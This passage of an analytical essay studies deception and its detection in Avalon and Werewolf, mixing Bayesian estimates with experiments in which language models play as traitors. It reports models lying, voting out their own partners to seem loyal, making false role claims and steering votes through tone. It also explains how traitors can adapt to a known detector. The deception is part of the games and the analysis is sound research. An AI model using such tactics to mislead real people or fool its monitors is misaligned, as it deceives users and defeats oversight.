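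| Success on a mission after two failures | The game, which a fail card would have won |
| A role assignment that contradicts the fail cards | Impossible to fake |

Votes appear twice because a loyal-looking vote hurts a traitor only if it changes the result, which depends on the other voters. In five-player Avalon, one player's vote changes the result only if the other four split evenly. If each of those four independently approves a team with probability 0.6, this happens 35% of the time, falling to 15% if the probability is 0.8. Players also talk before they vote, so a traitor can often tell whether a loyal-looking vote will change the result.

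*Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) models senders who can send messages with no penalty for lying, but who also have a second channel where misreporting is penalized. An Avalon player, who both talks and votes, is in a similar position. As the penalty shrinks toward zero, the model approaches one with only penalty-free talk. By the same logic, votes that almost never affect the game should be only slightly harder to fake than words.

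### What a successful mission proves

Suppose player 3 is loyal, two of the other four players are traitors, and players 1 and 2 complete the first mission successfully. If each traitor on a mission sabotages it with probability 0.7, independently, the six possible pairs of traitors would produce a success with these probabilities:

- {1,2}: 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, because both have to hold back
- {1,4}, {1,5}, {2,4} and {2,5}: 0.3 each
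- {4,5}: 1, because neither is on the team

These add up to 2.29. Player 1 is a traitor in the first pair and in two of the next four, so the probability that player 1 is a traitor is (0.09 + 0.3 + 0.3) / 2.29 = 0.30, down from 0.50. Player 4's probability rises to (0.3 + 0.3 + 1) / 2.29 = 0.70.

The result depends heavily on how often traitors sabotage.

| Chance that a traitor sabotages | Player 1 is a traitor | Player 4 is a traitor |
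|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 25% | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 50% | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 70% | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 |

If traitors never sabotage early, player 3 learns nothing from the success, although the loyal side is still one success nearer to winning. If player 3 still assumes that each traitor has a 70% chance of sabotaging, player 3 would put the chance that players 1 and 2 are both loyal at 44%, when it is really 17%, and would probably send them out again.

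At 70%, a success shifts player 3's beliefs more than the failed mission in the earlier example did. But the failure ruled out a possible pair of traitors under the rules, while player 3's inference from the success depends entirely on an estimate of how traitors behave.

### Is a point too much to pay?

Traitors who let the first mission succeed reduce their own chance of winning. As a rough estimate, if both sides are equally likely to win each later mission, the loyal side reaches three successes first 69% of the time when the first mission succeeds and 31% of the time when it fails.

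For the pass to be worthwhile, the trust it earns has to reduce the loyal side's chance on each later mission from 50% to about 28%. That is a lot to ask of one act of apparent loyalty. However, sabotage also has a cost, because it puts the traitor under suspicion. If the suspicion would raise the loyal side's later chances to 60%, a pass needs to reduce them only to about 37%. (These figures leave out the Assassin's guess.)

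The score also determines when it makes sense for a traitor to let a mission succeed. Once the loyal side has two successes, a third ends the missions, so the traitor has no later mission on which to exploit the trust this earns. Once two missions have failed, a traitor on the next team can win immediately by playing fail.

A mission that succeeds after two failures is very strong evidence that its team had no traitors, because a third failure would have won the traitors the game. A traitor could fake this signal only by giving up that win. When the score is two failures and one success, the fourth mission takes three of the five players, so if the traitors are trying to win, a success clears all three and identifies the other two as the traitors.

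### How often traitors hold back

In one experiment, *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* varied how much OpenAI's GPT-5.1 reasoned before each decision in games where every player was a copy of the model. Traitors passed early missions in none of the six games with low reasoning effort, five of six with medium effort and four of six with high effort.

The difference between nine of 12 and none of six is unlikely to be luck, but the low-effort group of six looks unusual. In the other five-player games at low effort, traitors passed early missions 27 times in 76 games, or 36%. The sets the paper describes add up to 70 games, so the 76 may include the six low-effort games already counted. The gap between 75% and 36% still suggests that more reasoning makes traitors more patient, though the data come from one model with one set of prompts. In one medium-effort game, a traitor passed the first and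 third missions before sabotaging one.

These percentages are shares of games, not of individual decisions, so they can't replace the 70% in the calculation above. A traitor gets one chance to pass on each early mission they join, so a single game can include no such decisions or more than one.

The large Avalon logs would be a good place to measure how often human traitors hold back a fail card to avoid suspicion, because they record the teams, the fail cards and the roles. Such patience may partly explain GRAIL's lower certainty about human traitors, but that lower certainty doesn't show how often they do it.

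### Voting out a partner

In Werewolf, a traitor can gain trust by voting against another traitor. Foaster recorded each model's private reasoning beside its public statements, and several werewolves described this as a trade. One, played by Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoned that "my single vote won't save him" and joined an almost unanimous vote against its partner. In a game with Kimi-K2, a werewolf facing certain elimination voted to eliminate its partner to confuse the village, and the partner voted against it in return, to look decisive.

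Foaster presents these as examples and doesn't report how often werewolves vote against each other. The examples are still useful because the werewolves' stated reasons match the theory. They voted against their partners when their own votes no longer mattered.

Misjudging this habit can lead a detector to the wrong conclusion. Suppose a village of six votes out one of its two werewolves, leaving a villager with four other players to judge. Three of them voted against the werewolf, but player 5 didn't. Assume that loyal players vote against an exposed werewolf 80% of the time and that players vote independently.

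| Chance that a werewolf votes against an exposed partner | Probability that player 5 is the other werewolf |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.84 |
| 80% | 0.25 |
| 95% | 0.07 |

If werewolves usually protect each other, player 5 looks guilty for refusing to vote against a werewolf, but the same refusal is evidence of innocence if werewolves vote against each other even more reliably than villagers vote against them.

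Earlier votes can expose a werewolf who makes this sacrifice. In another of Foaster's games, a player voted out a werewolf. A day later, the Witch, played by Grok 4, noticed that this player and the werewolf had supported each other in the opening election for mayor, before either was in danger. The Witch poisoned the player, who was also a werewolf.

### Habits a traitor can learn

That election vote was informative because the werewolves had been careless. Foaster found that in most games, Gemini 2.5 Flash's werewolves cast an isolated pair of votes for one of their own, which gave attentive villagers an easy clue. Other werewolves were more careful. In one game, a werewolf stayed out of the election because two candidates from the same team might draw suspicion, and it planned to keep some distance from its partner later.

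Any pattern a detector has learned from past games has the same weakness. A traitor who knows that the detector counts passing the first mission as a sign of loyalty can pass it, and one who knows that it checks for paired votes can vote differently. As the detector becomes better known, its old data become a poorer guide to how traitors now play. DeepRole is less exposed because the strategies it calculates already include traitors' attempts to look loyal.

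A deduction from the rules, such as ruling out players 4 and 5 as the traitor pair after players 1 and 2 fail a mission, holds even if the traitors know how the detector works. A traitor can still choose when to fail a mission, and so which teammates share the blame.

The agents in *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* kept notes between games, so they could learn one another's habits. In 50 games with the same five players, they referred to past behaviour 105 times in discussion. Over the last 30 games, the two players with the best reputations went on 46% more approved teams than the two with the worst.

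That trust was largely misplaced. The program dealt new roles at random before every game, so a player with a good record still had a 40% chance of being a traitor. The agents also wrote their notes after learning everyone's role, so a player who was dealt loyal roles more often would probably have collected more praise. One agent noticed the problem by game 35, warning that "anchoring off past games can be a trap".

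The notes describe Bob as "straightforward" 27 times after games in which he was loyal and never after games in which he was a traitor. The writer already knew Bob's role each time, so this pattern doesn't show that he played differently. Showing that would require descriptions of his behaviour written before the roles were revealed.

Learned habits look more promising in a comparison of games with and without memory. Across groups of five to ten players, traitors won 40 of 60 games when everyone had notes from earlier games and 48 of 60 when nobody did. The difference is about 1.7 standard errors even if we treat every game as independent, so it is suggestive at best. If the difference is real, the notes helped the loyal players more than they helped the traitors.

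### Hints, accusations and votes

If players risk nothing by voicing vague suspicion, listeners have little reason to act on it. In *Influence of Utterance Impressions on Decision-Making in LLM-to-LLM Discussions*, Watanabe and Kano (2025) tested this at the 2025 AIWolf contest, where programs play Werewolf against one another in conversation. They entered an agent based on GPT-4o that ended each day's speech by casting suspicion on a chosen player.

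In 15 of the five-player games, the agent played the Possessed, a human who secretly helps the single werewolf, and the village voted out the agent's target on the first day in 11 of them. In the 13-player games, only two of the agent's 27 attempts as a werewolf ended with the target's elimination. On the first day of a 13-player game, a random choice would remove any given player about 8% of the time, so two in 27 is no better than luck.

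Even those two are doubtful. In one, the three werewolves voted out the target with no votes from the village side. In the other, players outside the team had suspected the target since early in the game.

Watanabe and Kano read the logs to find out how the successful games differed from the failures. In the successful five-player games, the agent typically began the day by claiming to be the Seer and reporting that the player it suspected of being the real Seer was a werewolf. Other players took up the accusation, and the agent then asked for votes in its closing speech. In the failures, it often only hinted, with remarks like "Isn't that suspicious?"

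They conclude that explicit calls for votes, and the number of players making them, may matter more than hints. This is plausible, but they never ran the agent in the contest with its steering switched off, so the false Seer claim might have removed the same targets without the closing speech. The two sets of games also differ in size and in the speaker's role, so the contest can't show how much the wording mattered.

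The role may matter a good deal because it changes what a player risks by lying. The five-player game has only one werewolf, so a werewolf caught in a false claim can lose the game for its side at once. If the village catches the Possessed instead, it uses its vote on a human and the werewolf survives, so the Possessed can risk much bolder lies.

Empty talk can still move votes when listeners have no other information. In a separate experiment, Watanabe and Kano had 13 copies of GPT-4o discuss two training plans that had meaningless labels and no content. Four speakers used encouraging language for one plan, four used worrying language for the other, and five neutral participants voted. The encouraging side won 84% of the votes when the question was which plan to choose, and the worrying side won 89% when it was which plan to reject.

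Each side had the same number of speakers and neither had any facts, so tone must have made the difference. Werewolf players also have votes, deaths and claims to consider, which may be one reason the hints had so little effect in the contest.

### A lie has to fit later events

Dialogue can be useful evidence because a statement that carries no immediate penalty can still hurt the speaker later. It commits them to a story that events may contradict. Suppose a lie raises the traitors' chance of winning by 20 percentage points if the village believes it and lowers it by 40 if someone exposes it. The lie helps the traitors on average only if the chance of exposure is below one in three.

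Traitors can also slip by revealing something most players don't know. In Foaster's games, the werewolves and the Witch learn whom the werewolves attacked, but if the Witch saves the victim, the others are told only that nobody died. Werewolves played by several models gave themselves away by naming the victim. One, played by Gemini 2.5 Pro, said "we now know that was Diana", and the villagers, played by GPT-5, spotted the mistake and voted that werewolf out.

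A slip like this isn't proof, because the Witch also knows the victim. To an ordinary villager, each of the other five players starts with a 40% chance of being a werewolf. If the two werewolves and the Witch are equally likely to let the name slip, the chance rises to 67% for the player who does. In one game, the Witch made the slip and then denied being the Witch, and the villagers eliminated their own ally.

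A werewolf played by Kimi-K2 used this ambiguity. After naming the victim, it claimed to be the Witch, expecting the real one to stay hidden. The claim won it some time, but the real Witch knew it was false and eventually used the poison to undo the deception. A false role claim can therefore be soft evidence for most of the village but a hard constraint for the player who holds that role, and the werewolf can't know in advance who that player is.

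Exposing a false claim also takes time. Late in another game, the Seer correctly accused a werewolf played by Grok 4. The werewolf replied that it was the real Seer and had found its accuser to be a werewolf. At least one of them had to be lying, but the only other villager left believed the werewolf and voted out the Seer, and the werewolves won.

With more players alive, the village could have voted out both claimants on successive days, trading its Seer for a werewolf. Wolitzky describes a similar solution for a receiver with two advisers. If the receiver can respond to any disagreement with an action that both advisers dislike, they should both tell the truth. The werewolf's game had no second day on which to carry out this threat, so even a lie that was very easy to check carried little risk.

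Foaster's whole-game figures fit the idea that deception gets harder over time. They give the share of days on which the village eliminated one of its own while a particular model played the werewolves. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, this share fell from about 60% on the first day to 44% on the second, and for Kimi-K2 it fell from 53% to 30%. Of the seven models, all from 2025, only GPT-5's rate stayed the same, at about 93% on both days.

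With two werewolves among five survivors, a random elimination would remove a villager 60% of the time, so GPT-5 was the only model whose first-day results were clearly better than chance for the werewolves. The later fall can't be attributed to contradictions in the werewolves' statements, because by the second day the villagers also had votes, a revealed role and perhaps another result from the Seer to go on. The second-day results also include only the games that lasted that long.

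Contradictions help only if someone notices them. In a game with four players left, a werewolf thanked the Witch for saving it the night before. The Witch, played by Gemini 2.5 Flash, had saved someone else, so it had proof that the werewolf was lying. It confirmed the werewolf's story anyway, declared the werewolf innocent and led the village to eliminate a loyal player.
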